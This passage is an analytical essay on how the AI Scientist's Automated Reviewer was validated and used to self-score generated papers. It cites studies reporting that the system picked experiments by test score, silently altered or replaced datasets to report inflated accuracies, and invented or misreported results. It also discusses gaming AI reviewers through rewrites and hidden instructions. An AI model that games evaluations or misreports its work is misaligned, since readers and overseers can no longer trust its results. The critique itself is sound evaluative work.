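The developers claim only that the reviewer's balanced accuracy is comparable with that of humans. They cut each pool down to equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers and compared the resulting accuracies with a z-test, a standard test for a difference between two proportions. Neither difference was significant: the reviewer scored 0.691 and the humans 0.660 on the older papers (p = 0.319), and the reviewer scored 0.660 and the humans 0.663 on the 2025 papers (p = 0.921).

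A high p-value means that a gap of the observed size would be unsurprising if the two were equal, but it would also be unsurprising under many other assumptions. A test with only 20 papers on each side would usually show "no significant difference" between a NeurIPS committee and a coin toss.

Given the confidence intervals, the reviewer could plausibly be anywhere from three points worse to nine points better than the human committee on the older papers, and from about six points worse to five points better on the 2025 papers. Six points is a substantial difference, since the committee itself is only 16 points better than chance.

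Researchers usually support a claim of equality with an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the largest gap they would consider negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that margin. The developers set no such margin. Their data would support a claim that the 2026 reviewer is within ten points of the human committee on this measure, but not that it is within three.

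Only the F1 differences were statistically significant, and they mostly reflect the different base rates. However, the main text of the Nature paper reports that the reviewer's agreement with humans is comparable to agreement between humans, then calls these results statistically significant and cites both the z-test and the F1 test.

### Agreement with the average referee

In 2024, Lu and colleagues also compared the model with human referees using scores instead of decisions. They measured correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall perfectly together. For the 500 ICLR 2022 papers, the correlation was 0.14 between the scores of two randomly chosen referees of the same paper, and 0.18 between the model's score and the average of all the referees' scores. They concluded that the model agrees with the average referee more closely than individual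 referees agree with each other.

The two numbers are not comparable, because it is easier to agree with an average than with a single score. Each referee's score depends partly on the paper and partly on personal taste or luck. Averaging several scores cancels some of the luck, so the scores of any reviewer who responds to the paper at all will correlate better with the average than with one referee's scores.

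The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose all referees' scores have a variance of 1, and any two referees of the same paper have a correlation of *r*. The average of *k* referees then has a variance of [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*, while its covariance with one further referee is still *r*. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the expected correlation between one human and the average of *k* others:

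*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.14, an extra human referee's expected correlation with the average is 0.21 for three referees and 0.24 for four, slightly higher than the model's 0.18. The margin of error on a correlation from 500 papers is about ±0.09, so the data do not show that the model is worse than a human referee, and they give even less reason to think it is better.

The 0.14 figure is suspiciously low. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, computed the same correlation for all ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024, using 244,226 pairs of reviews, and got 0.40. ICLR referees can change their scores after discussion, which probably makes the scores more similar. But *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) also found correlations well above 0.14 at ICLR 2023, rising from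 0.24 among referees with low confidence in their own reviews to 0.49 among the most confident.

| Correlation between two referees | Expected correlation of one referee with the average of three | With the average of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (Lu and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.24 (ICLR 2023, low confidence) | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 (ICLR 2017–2024) | 0.52 | 0.54 |

If the higher figures are right, a human referee's correlation with the average score is two or three times the 2024 reviewer's. This may understate the model's performance, since whatever lowered the human correlation in Lu and colleagues' sample could have lowered the model's too. The fairest comparison is within their data, where the model's correlation of 0.18 is slightly below the 0.21 to 0.24 expected of a human referee.

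### Predicting decisions and judging merit

Conference decisions are noisy, so no reviewer, human or automated, could predict them perfectly. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted. The 2014 experiment gave nearly the same result.

Konan and colleagues estimated how accurately someone who knew every paper's probability of acceptance could predict a committee's decisions. They assumed that this probability is fixed for each paper and that each committee's decision is an independent draw with that probability. They chose the spread of probabilities that reproduces the acceptance and disagreement rates at NeurIPS 2021, which gave an accuracy of 80% on a balanced set. This is probably a little high, because they combined an acceptance rate of 26% with the disagreement rate for all 882 papers, whose acceptance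 rate was 22.7%. Taking both rates from the same set of papers gives about 79% with the withdrawn papers and 76% without them.

A NeurIPS committee's 65% is well below this ceiling because the committee's own decision is also partly luck. The Automated Reviewer merges five reviews, which makes its decision less random than a single committee's. It could therefore match a committee at predicting decisions while being worse at judging which papers are good.

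If several committees read the same paper, their random errors tend to cancel out, and their combined verdict gets closer to what the field thinks of it. But if the Automated Reviewer overrates long papers with many references, it will do so every time. Konan and colleagues' simple model, which used only features like these, scored 61%, while the 2026 reviewer scored 66% on the 2025 papers. The test sets differ, and the simple model was trained on past decisions while o4-mini was not. Still, a reviewer could get most of its score from features like these without following a paper's argument.

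Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. Such papers may have no right answer, so a mismatch with the conference's decision is weak evidence against an automated reviewer.

In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work with much the same idea. If ICLR accepted such a paper because its referees overlooked the problem, an automated reviewer that also overlooked it would be marked right, and one that caught it and rejected the paper would be marked wrong. Agreement with past decisions therefore can't show whether a reviewer checks the science or just recognises what accepted papers tend to look like. Testing this requires giving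 the reviewer papers with known errors and seeing whether it finds them.

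## Using the Automated Reviewer to score the AI Scientist's own papers

After comparing the Automated Reviewer with ICLR's decisions, the developers used it to grade papers that The AI Scientist had written. Human referees have scored only three of those papers, so most of the evidence about their quality is self-scores, which are scores from the pipeline's own reviewer.

The scores can be used to compare the language models that can run the pipeline. In 2024, Lu and colleagues read the generated papers, judged that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the best ones and GPT-4o the second best, and cited the Automated Reviewer's scores as confirmation. The first version of the AI Scientist was also designed to feed the scores back into idea generation, but the 2024 runs skipped that step, so at least the system had not adapted to its own reviewer.

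*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* uses the Automated Reviewer's scores as evidence that the AI Scientist's papers get better with newer language models and with more experiments. Sakana AI calls the improvement with newer models "a clear scaling law" and concludes that future versions of the AI Scientist will be substantially more capable.

### Thirteen models and six papers

The figure behind the first claim plots average self-scores against the release date of the model that wrote the papers. Its 13 points run from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. The fitted line has a p-value below 0.00001 and an R² of 0.517, which means release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Each point for v2 is the average of six papers (two write-ups for each of three ideas), and each point for the first version is the average of three.

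That p-value seems to treat every paper as a separate observation. An R² of 0.517 gives a p-value below 0.00001 only with about 30 or more observations. With 13, one for each model, it gives about 0.006. All the papers by one model share a release date, so the number of models matters more than the number of papers. Averaging removes noise, though, so the 13 model averages would probably fit the line better than the individual papers do, and the upward trend in scores is unlikely to be luck.

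It is less clear that the newer models alone caused the rise. The developers fitted one line through papers from both versions of the system, so if the newer models ran mostly in v2, some of the rise could come from v2's better pipeline. The v2 experiments behind both claims also covered a narrow range of topics. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, two image datasets that researchers often use to study whether a model relies on misleading shortcuts.

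The evidence on experiments comes from runs with Claude Sonnet 4. The developers gave the last two stages of the search a combined budget of 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes (experiment attempts). They saved the results of the third stage and simulated smaller budgets by using only its first 2, 4 or 8 nodes. This design is sensible because the different budgets start from the same work. For each budget, the system wrote six papers, again two for each of three ideas, and the reviewer graded each paper five times. The figure shows the average of these 30 scores, with error bars calculated from all 30. Its vertical axis runs only from 3.2 to 4.0, so the improvement is less than one point on a ten-point scale.

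Thirty reviews of six papers are much weaker evidence than one review each of 30 papers. If the system happens to write an unusually good paper, all five of its scores go up together. If *ρ* is the correlation between two reviews of the same paper, the 30 scores are worth about

30 / (1 + 4*ρ)

independent ones. That is 30 if the reviews have nothing in common, 10 if *ρ* is 0.5, and 6 if the reviewer gives a paper the same score every time.

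Errors in repeated reviews of the same paper are probably highly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this kind of correlation by repeatedly asking the same language model which of two answers was better. The correlation between a model's errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. If the Automated Reviewer's scores behave similarly, the 30 reviews are equivalent to six to eight independent ones, and the error bars should be about twice as long. Two papers on the same idea also tend to resemble each other, which lowers the equivalent number of independent reviews further. Extra reviews would mostly give a more precise estimate of o4-mini's average score for these six papers. To learn whether more experiments generally lead to better papers, the developers would need more papers, especially ones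 that cover more ideas.

### The same papers with lower scores

The 2024 preprint and the supplement to the 2026 Nature paper both contain tables of the Automated Reviewer's scores for papers written by the first version of the AI Scientist. These papers cover three topics: diffusion models, small language models, and "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. Each cell below gives the 2024 figure first and the 2026 figure second.

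| Topic | Model that wrote the papers | Papers | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 38 / 37 | 3.82 / 2.97 | 6 / 4 |
| Diffusion | GPT-4o | 16 / 16 | 3.70 / 2.81 | 5 / 3 |
| Diffusion | DeepSeek Coder | 31 / 28 | 3.32 / 2.61 | 5 / 3 |
| Diffusion | Llama 3.1 405B | 21 / 20 | 2.30 / 1.30 | 3 / 2 |
| Language modelling | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20 / 19 | 4.05 / 2.89 | 5 / 3 |
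| Language modelling | GPT-4o | 16 / 15 | 3.25 / 2.60 | 5 / 3 |
| Language modelling | DeepSeek Coder | 23 / 19 | 3.21 / 2.63 | 4 / 3 |
| Language modelling | Llama 3.1 405B | 21 / 19 | 2.31 / 1.16 | 3 / 2 |
| Grokking | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 25 / 25 | 3.44 / 3.40 | 5 / 5 |
| Grokking | GPT-4o | 13 / 12 | 2.92 / 2.67 | 3 / 3 |
| Grokking | DeepSeek Coder | 36 / 32 | 3.13 / 2.81 | 4 / 4 |
| Grokking | Llama 3.1 405B | 30 / 27 | 2.00 / 1.11 | 3 / 2 |

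In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, Lu and colleagues claimed that the system could write papers that their reviewer would score above a leading conference's acceptance threshold, which was a score of 6. Only one of the twelve runs produced a paper that scored 6, and none produced one that scored higher. The ten papers that Lu and colleagues showcased scored between 3 and 5.

The highest score in the 2026 tables is 5. The developers do not mention re-scoring old papers, but the tables almost certainly describe the same runs as in 2024. Each run has the same number of ideas and the same approximate cost, and none has more papers than before. The supplement also reprints three of the papers showcased in 2024. The new scores presumably come from the o4-mini reviewer, since it is the only one the supplement describes.

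The developers do not say why the total number of papers fell from 290 to 269, but the missing papers cannot explain the lower scores. GPT-4o's diffusion run has 16 papers in both tables, yet its average fell from 3.70 to 2.81. One of the reprinted papers, on language models that write in several styles, scored 5 in 2024, but no language-modelling paper in the 2026 tables scores above 3.

So none of these papers reaches the conference threshold when scored by the developers' own newer reviewer. The Nature paper makes the weaker claim that papers by recent models approach, on average, borderline quality for a workshop. This claim relies on treating a conference score of 4 as borderline for a workshop, and the developers acknowledge that conference scores don't map exactly to workshop scores.

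The fall also shows how much a self-score depends on the reviewer. Yang and colleagues note that when a score changes because the judge changed, accuracy figures alone cannot show whether the new judge is more capable or just biased differently. Human scores for the same papers would help settle that, but nobody has collected them. Until someone does, self-scores from 2024 and 2026 should not be compared. Sonnet 3.5's diffusion papers averaged 3.82 under the old reviewer, and Sonnet 4's averages in the node budget experiment were between 3.2 and 4.0 under the new one. A reader who compared these numbers directly might conclude that a newer model and a redesigned pipeline had made almost no difference.

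### What an "accept" is worth

The table applies the 2026 reviewer's error rates on ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 (0.45 for false positives and 0.17 for false negatives) to two pools of 1,000 papers. In the first pool, 35% of papers deserve acceptance, as in the ICLR test, and in the second, 5% do.

| Papers that merit acceptance | Papers the reviewer accepts | Correct acceptances | Share of acceptances that are correct |
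|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 583 | 291 | 50% |
| 50 | 469 | 42 | 9% |

In the second pool, the reviewer accepts 42 of the 50 good papers, but also 428 of the 950 others. This pool has one-seventh as many good papers as the first, but the reviewer accepts only a fifth fewer papers. Judging the system by how many of its papers the reviewer accepts would therefore badly overestimate it. Rejections are still informative, since 98% of those in the second pool are correct.

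*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this when the error rates are known, by estimating the share of papers that deserve acceptance from the share the judge accepts. With the rates above, the reviewer accepts a share of 0.45 + 0.38*θ*, where *θ* is the share that deserve acceptance. If it accepted 50% of the papers, *θ* would be about 13%.

All of this assumes that the reviewer makes errors at the same rates on generated papers as on human ones, but the developers' tables show that it does not. With its error rates on human papers, the reviewer should accept at least 45% of any large pool, even one with no good papers. But in nine of the twelve runs in the 2026 tables, no paper scored above 3 ("reject"). Those nine runs contain 175 of the 269 papers, so at most 35% of all the papers scored 4 or more, and none reached 6.

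This is probably because most of these papers were much worse than a typical ICLR reject. Conferences reject many competent papers that fall just short, which are the easiest for a reviewer to accept by mistake. The false positive rate on the weak papers of 2024 was therefore probably far below 0.45. If it were 0.05 and the false negative rate stayed the same, 47% of acceptances in the second pool would be correct instead of 9%. The 9% figure illustrates how base rates work and is not an estimate for The AI Scientist.

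There are also reasons why the reviewer might be too generous to generated papers, especially as they become more polished:

- **Different flaws.** A human author rarely invents a table of results or describes an experiment that the code did not run. Language models sometimes do both, and the ICLR test says little about whether the reviewer would notice.
- **Shared blind spots.** In v2, OpenAI's o3 proposes the ideas and criticises the code, and OpenAI's o4-mini reviews the paper. If both models lack the same piece of knowledge, the reviewer will miss the mistake that the writer made. Kim (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviewers that human reviewers do not share, including limited knowledge of subfields.
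- **Selection.** Suppose the system writes five papers that do not merit acceptance, and the reviewer accepts each with a probability of 0.45. If the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that it accepts at least one. Picking the paper with the best score partly means picking the paper on which the reviewer made the biggest mistake. Revising a paper until an AI reviewer approves of it carries a similar risk.

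Simple favouritism, where a model scores its own papers higher than others, does not seem to be a large problem. In 2024, GPT-4o gave its own papers an average score of 3.3 and Sonnet 3.5's papers an average of 3.8.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the first version of the system. They ran it with GPT-4o and asked it for research on recommender systems that use less energy. Their template trained a simple recommendation algorithm on MovieLens-100k, a small dataset of film ratings. They supplied two seed ideas and the system generated ten more. It labelled all twelve as novel, although several were established techniques, such as training on small batches of data.

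Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts of six to eight pages, and the system's own reviewer rejected all of them. Beel and colleagues agreed that the papers were poor. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural problems such as missing figures, repeated material, or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". The median paper cited five sources, most of them old.

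Some of the experiments were also unsound. One was meant to compare several settings of a method for testing models with less compute, but the code used the same setting every time and never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The manuscript presented the low-compute method as more accurate than the standard one, which the method's design rules out. Another paper claimed to save energy because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up.

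The reviewer identified almost none of this and, according to Beel and colleagues, none of the serious problems. It criticized the paper for weak theoretical justification and for using a single small dataset. The dataset criticism was fair, but that limitation came from the template.

The seven rejections are also weaker evidence of good judgement than they seem. GPT-4o's own decisions in the 2024 test were so harsh that, at the same error rates, it would reject seven bad papers in a row 75% of the time, and seven good ones 15% of the time. Beel and colleagues saw the same severity when they gave the reviewer ten human-written papers, half of which a venue had accepted. It rejected nine. (They report that four of the nine were accepted papers, and that the only paper it accepted was one the venue had rejected. These can't both be right. If the second is correct, it rejected all five accepted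 papers.)

The study is small, covering one topic, one dataset and one language model, and it tested neither v2 nor the 2026 reviewer. But the developers' case study, the rejected paper on diffusion models with the faulty enlarging layer, shows a similar pattern. The paper proposed splitting a network into a "global" branch and a "local" branch, which was supposed to work on the enlarged input. Lu and colleagues suspect that the method worked because the two branches acted like a pair of specialists, not for the reason the paper gives. The paper also named the wrong hardware and described a result that was 3.3% worse as an improvement.

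The review asked for more detail about the faulty layer without identifying the fault, and it missed the misreported result. Two of its five weaknesses concern "aggregators", including an "autoencoder aggregator", but the network code that Lu and colleagues print contains no aggregator. The phrase may have come from the example review in the prompt. Lu and colleagues note that finding the paper's real shortcomings took some expertise in the field.

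A poor review can still give a roughly correct score, because weak papers tend to have many visible faults. These scores become less reliable as the writing improves. A newer model's papers could score higher because they have no placeholders and cite more sources, even if they still misreport their experiments and the science is no better.

### Whether a biased score can still rank models

The best defence of the scaling claims is that they can hold even if the scores are inaccurate. If the reviewer is too harsh or too generous by the same amount for every model, comparing two models cancels out the bias.

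If the reviewer accepts a share 0.45 + 0.38*θ* of each model's papers, as in the formula above, the difference between two models' acceptance rates is 0.38 times the true difference. The comparison therefore understates the gap but has the right sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same argument about language-model judges in general, that errors only rescale a difference when their rates are equal on both sides and can distort it otherwise.

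Comparing two models by their acceptance rates can be very misleading if the reviewer's error rates differ between them. Suppose 10% of each model's papers merit acceptance, and the reviewer accepts 83% of the good papers from both. But one model writes more fluently, so the reviewer accepts 45% of its bad papers and only 30% of the other's. It will then accept 49% of the first model's papers and 35% of the second's. Someone who assumed equal error rates would conclude that the first model produces 36 more good papers per hundred, when both produce 10.

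In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this kind of instability in real data. Language-model judges graded Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. One judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers (0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but clearly better on Qwen's (0.38). In one comparison, a correction that assumed equal error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

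The two sets of self-scores allow a limited check on The AI Scientist, because two different reviewers seem to have graded the same papers. Both reviewers scored Sonnet 3.5's papers highest and Llama's lowest on all three topics, which supports the defence, since these large differences remained when the reviewer changed. The smaller difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder did not remain. Averaged over all topics, GPT-4o was slightly ahead in 2024, but the two tied at 2.70 in 2026.

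Comparisons between topics are much less consistent across the two reviewers. The 2024 reviewer gave Sonnet 3.5 its highest average for language modelling and its lowest for grokking, and the 2026 reviewer reversed that order. Sonnet's language-modelling papers scored 1.16 points lower with the 2026 reviewer, while its grokking papers scored only 0.04 lower, so at least one reviewer has a bias that varies with the subject. A bias that varies with the age of the model that wrote the paper would be a bigger problem for the scaling claims, and these tables cannot rule it out because all four models date from the same period.

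To test for that, human referees would have to score papers by older and newer models without knowing which model wrote them. The developers could then calculate the reviewer's error rates for each group. Fiedler recommends this kind of check before anyone applies a single correction to several models. Someone should also inspect the code, because faulty experiments can be hard to detect from a paper's text.

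The 13 points in the figure represent at most 78 papers, so having three referees review each paper would take no more than 234 reviews. That would be enough to see whether human scores also rise with release date. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.45, the developers would need more papers, about 160 from each group, all rejected by the human referees.

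## What other tests of language-model reviewers have found

Inspecting code and logs does expose faults that a finished paper hides. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this on research by The AI Scientist v2 and by Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that runs experiments and writes papers. They looked for four faults:

- choosing benchmarks (standard test datasets) that make a method look good;
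- data leakage, where a model trains on the data that later serves to test it;
- reporting only the metrics that favour the method;
- running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result.

For each fault, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to identify which of 200 projects had it. Half did, so guessing would score 50%. In one condition the model got only each project's paper, and in the other it also got the logs and code.

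| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The data leakage result is partly due to how the test was made. Luo and colleagues found too few natural leaks, so they created some by editing the code and logs of existing projects. They don't mention changing the papers, and an unchanged paper would contain no trace of the leak. They also planted some of the metric misuse. The other two faults allow a fairer comparison, and for those the logs and code added 15 to 17 points. The design does not separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

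Even when given all the material, the model reported the fault in 30% of the projects that did not have it. If one project in five had a given fault, only about 40% of the projects the model flagged for it would have it.

Selective reporting is a particular risk in v2 because a language model picks which experiment to continue. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Researchers are supposed to choose by validation results and look at the test data only at the end. With the real scores, v2 chose the best candidate 82% of the time and never chose the worst. After the reversal, it chose the originally worst candidate, which now had the best test score, 49% of the time. Choosing an experiment by its test score inflates that score, and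 a reviewer can't detect this from a paper that describes only the chosen experiment.

Luo and colleagues also gave v2 data in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were deliberately wrong, which limits legitimate accuracy to about 80% or 70%, respectively. In five of 20 runs, v2 used only part of the data or generated its own dataset, and four of those runs reported accuracies of 97% to 100%. v2 did not always disclose these changes in its papers.

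### Finding errors in the text

Other errors are there to see in the paper, and human referees often miss them. Between 2022 and 2024, Nihar Shah worked with the organisers of a leading AI conference to put a paper with a planted error through its review process. According to the slides for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), there were three versions of the paper, each with one major error in a key contribution, and referees wrote 79 reviews. Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reports that 54 reviewers said nothing about the faulty part, 19 called it sound and one questioned it. (Makkuni gives these as the counts for the most blatant error, but they probably cover all three versions, since they account for 74 of the 79 reviews.)

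In a test on a single paper with three errors, GPT-4 found one error every time, another only when the prompt directed it to the right place, and the third never. The exact rates may not hold for other papers, but the result suggests that a language-model reviewer can match human referees and still be poor at finding errors.

Later studies planted errors in many more papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) built 713 test cases from papers at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, by inserting errors that invalidate a key claim. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subject areas, including econometrics and genomics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten psychology papers with ten errors each. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) put 357 errors into 30 recent preprints,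 half in machine learning and half in astrophysics.

| Study | Field | Best single system | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5 | 39%, in its ten likeliest guesses |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | OpenAIReview, running on GPT-5.5 | 72% |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% |
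| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% |

OpenAIReview is an open-source tool that works through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, which combines several models, reads the cited papers and runs code to check numbers.

The planted errors differ in kind and difficulty, so the rows don't form a ranking. None of these results is for o4-mini, the model behind the 2026 reviewer. GPT-5 is newer than o4-mini and led the five models that Xi and colleagues tested, so o4-mini would probably find fewer than 39% of the errors planted in that test.

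A reviewer's instructions can matter as much as its model. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors in the machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. With a 978-line prompt that spelled out what to check, the same models found 81%, 72% and 51%. The Automated Reviewer gets a conference review form, which asks for an overall judgement and has no such detailed procedure for checking formulas, numbers and citations.

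Litvak's results also cast doubt on merging five reviews from the same model. Running a model three times on the same papers revealed no additional errors. Combining different models, however, raised the total from 71 errors for the best system to 91 for all the general-purpose models together. Nguyen and colleagues also saw a gain from combining models, though a smaller one (72% to 83%). The Automated Reviewer's merging step might even leave out errors that only one of the five reviews found, because its prompt calls for consensus.

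Seven of the errors Litvak inserted were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the pre-registration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either deletion. AI-written papers are likely to have this kind of fault, since v2 can discard unfavourable runs or replace a dataset without reporting it.

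False alarms are harder to measure, because the original papers contain real errors too. Zubeldia and colleagues had other language models and computer checks assess what each reviewer flagged in the unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. But in the machine-learning papers, 67% of the leading systems' flags for mathematical errors were false. The scientists who assessed AI reviews for Kim also recorded five misquotations, including one where the AI reviewer went on to call the authors' claim incorrect.

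AI reviewers find errors that referees missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a GPT-5 checker that searched published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Human experts examined 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263 (83%).

Many researchers also find the feedback useful. In a survey at the AAAI conference in 2026, respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*). But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors. On the public version of OpenAIReview, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked.

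In late 2024, ICLR ran a randomised trial while reviewing papers for its 2025 conference. Claude Sonnet 3.5 suggested improvements to reviews that referees had submitted. According to the slides from NeurIPS, 27% of the referees who got suggestions updated their reviews, about 17 percentage points more than among those who got none. Human evaluators preferred the revised reviews, but the trial found no significant effect on acceptance rates.

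In all of these uses, a person can read each comment and ignore the bad ones, but nobody does that when a pipeline reduces its own reviews to a score.

### Predicting conference decisions

Newer automated reviewers agree with conferences more often than Sakana AI's Automated Reviewer does. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that works in stages and searches an index of about a million papers for related work. On 650 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026, it matched the conference's decision 76.2% of the time with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and 67.2% with MiniMax M2.7. The Automated Reviewer's accuracy was between 63% and 66% in its three tests.

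The 76.2% is plain accuracy, which means little unless we know what share of these papers ICLR accepted. The reviewer's correlation of 0.57 with the average human rating is more informative. It is slightly above the 0.52 to 0.54 expected of a human referee if two ICLR referees' ratings correlate at 0.40. But only 50 of the 650 papers came from ICLR 2026, so the model's training data may have included the outcomes of many of the others.

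Nguyen and colleagues tested OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 on an easier task. They paired strong papers with weak ones and checked whether the weak paper drew more comments, which it did in 83% of pairs. Most pairs came from opposite extremes, such as one of the most cited papers and a rejected paper that no other venue published. For pairs of a paper the conference had accepted and highlighted and an ordinary reject, the figure was 66%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 89%.

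Some validation sets are too small to give precise results. The AI-Researcher paper (2025), which describes another system that automates research, tests the system's reviewer on only 32 pairs of papers, so the margin of error is up to 17 percentage points either way.

Baumann and colleagues used a detector to identify AI-generated reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions, then compared human and AI scores on 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. The average human score predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the average AI score. Part of this gap may come from area chairs giving less weight to reviews that looked machine-written.

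Better agreement would make a self-score less noisy, but most acceptances would still be wrong when few papers merit acceptance. Suppose a reviewer judged 76% of accepted papers and 76% of rejected ones correctly. In a pool where only 5% of papers merit acceptance, 14% of the reviewer's acceptances would be correct, compared with 9% at the 2026 reviewer's error rates.

It also would not reveal leaked data or discarded runs, because conference referees rarely see those either. Even for errors in the text, learning from referees may not help much. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, found 1.7% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine-learning papers. Its small size is probably part of the reason, but training on that many reviews did not make up for it.

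One result suggests that The AI Scientist's reviewing procedure produces better reviews than the same model without it, at least as judged by another language model. Vats and colleagues ran the v2 reviewer on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a language-model judge compare its reviews with their own. The judge rated their own reviews more technically accurate in 50% of pairs and less accurate in 22%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed without The AI Scientist's procedure, the figures were 62% and 12%.

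### Revising a paper until the reviewer approves

A score can stop being a fair measure of papers once people write to raise it. Baumann and colleagues tested this on 60 ICLR 2026 papers. They gave a language model each paper's source text and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. The model ran no new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper.

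The rewrites added hedging words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Baumann and colleagues describe most of the more substantial changes as invented interpretations that the results did not support. The rewrites may have made some papers clearer, which would justify a slightly higher presentation score, but they did not change the evidence.

A shift of 0.45 is large compared with the differences in The AI Scientist's self-scores. In the test that gave v2 more experiment attempts, all the average scores were within 0.8 points of each other. If o4-mini responds to style as these reviewers did, better prose could explain a good part of a difference of that size.

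Vats and colleagues allowed much deeper revisions. Their system revised 25 rejected and five borderline ICLR papers over five rounds, editing the code, running new experiments and rewriting the manuscript. The original human reviews guided the first round, and the system's own AI reviewer guided the rest. As an outside check, Vats and colleagues scored every version with Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI tool whose comments the system never received.

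| Reviewer | Average score, original | Average score, best revision | Gain | Papers scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own | 5.37 | 6.53 | 1.16 | 12, then 30 |
| Stanford Reviewer | 5.50 | 6.15 | 0.65 | 3, then 19 |

The gain in outside scores is a little over half the gain in internal scores. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved and that the system was not just adapting to one reviewer. This conclusion has some support, since the revisions included real experiments and the average outside score also rose in later rounds. When the system revised without reviews, using the same fixed prompt each time, its own reviewer's scores rose much less.

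The gains in the table are too high because they use each paper's best score from five revisions. If scores for an unchanged paper varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of five scores would beat the average by 0.58 points through luck alone.

Stanford Reviewer is also a weaker check than a human referee, because AI reviewers tend to score papers similarly. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the scores of different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. A revision that raises one AI reviewer's score is therefore likely to raise another's, whether or not it would raise a human's.

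The system's revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. Vats and colleagues checked the remaining objections to ideas and found that the earlier papers the reviewer cited were real and relevant. It counts in the reviewer's favour that it did not simply drop its objections after enough rounds of revision.

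Vats and colleagues describe CycleResearcher, which goes beyond revising single papers by using scores from its own reviewer, CycleReviewer, to train its writing model on which papers to prefer. In their comparison, the language-model judge rated their reviews more technically accurate than CycleReviewer's in at least 99% of pairs. A writing model that learns from such a weak reviewer could get steadily better scores without doing better research, and only outside judgements of its papers would show the difference. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, for example with hidden instructions, which most conferences forbid.

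### Judging ideas before there are results

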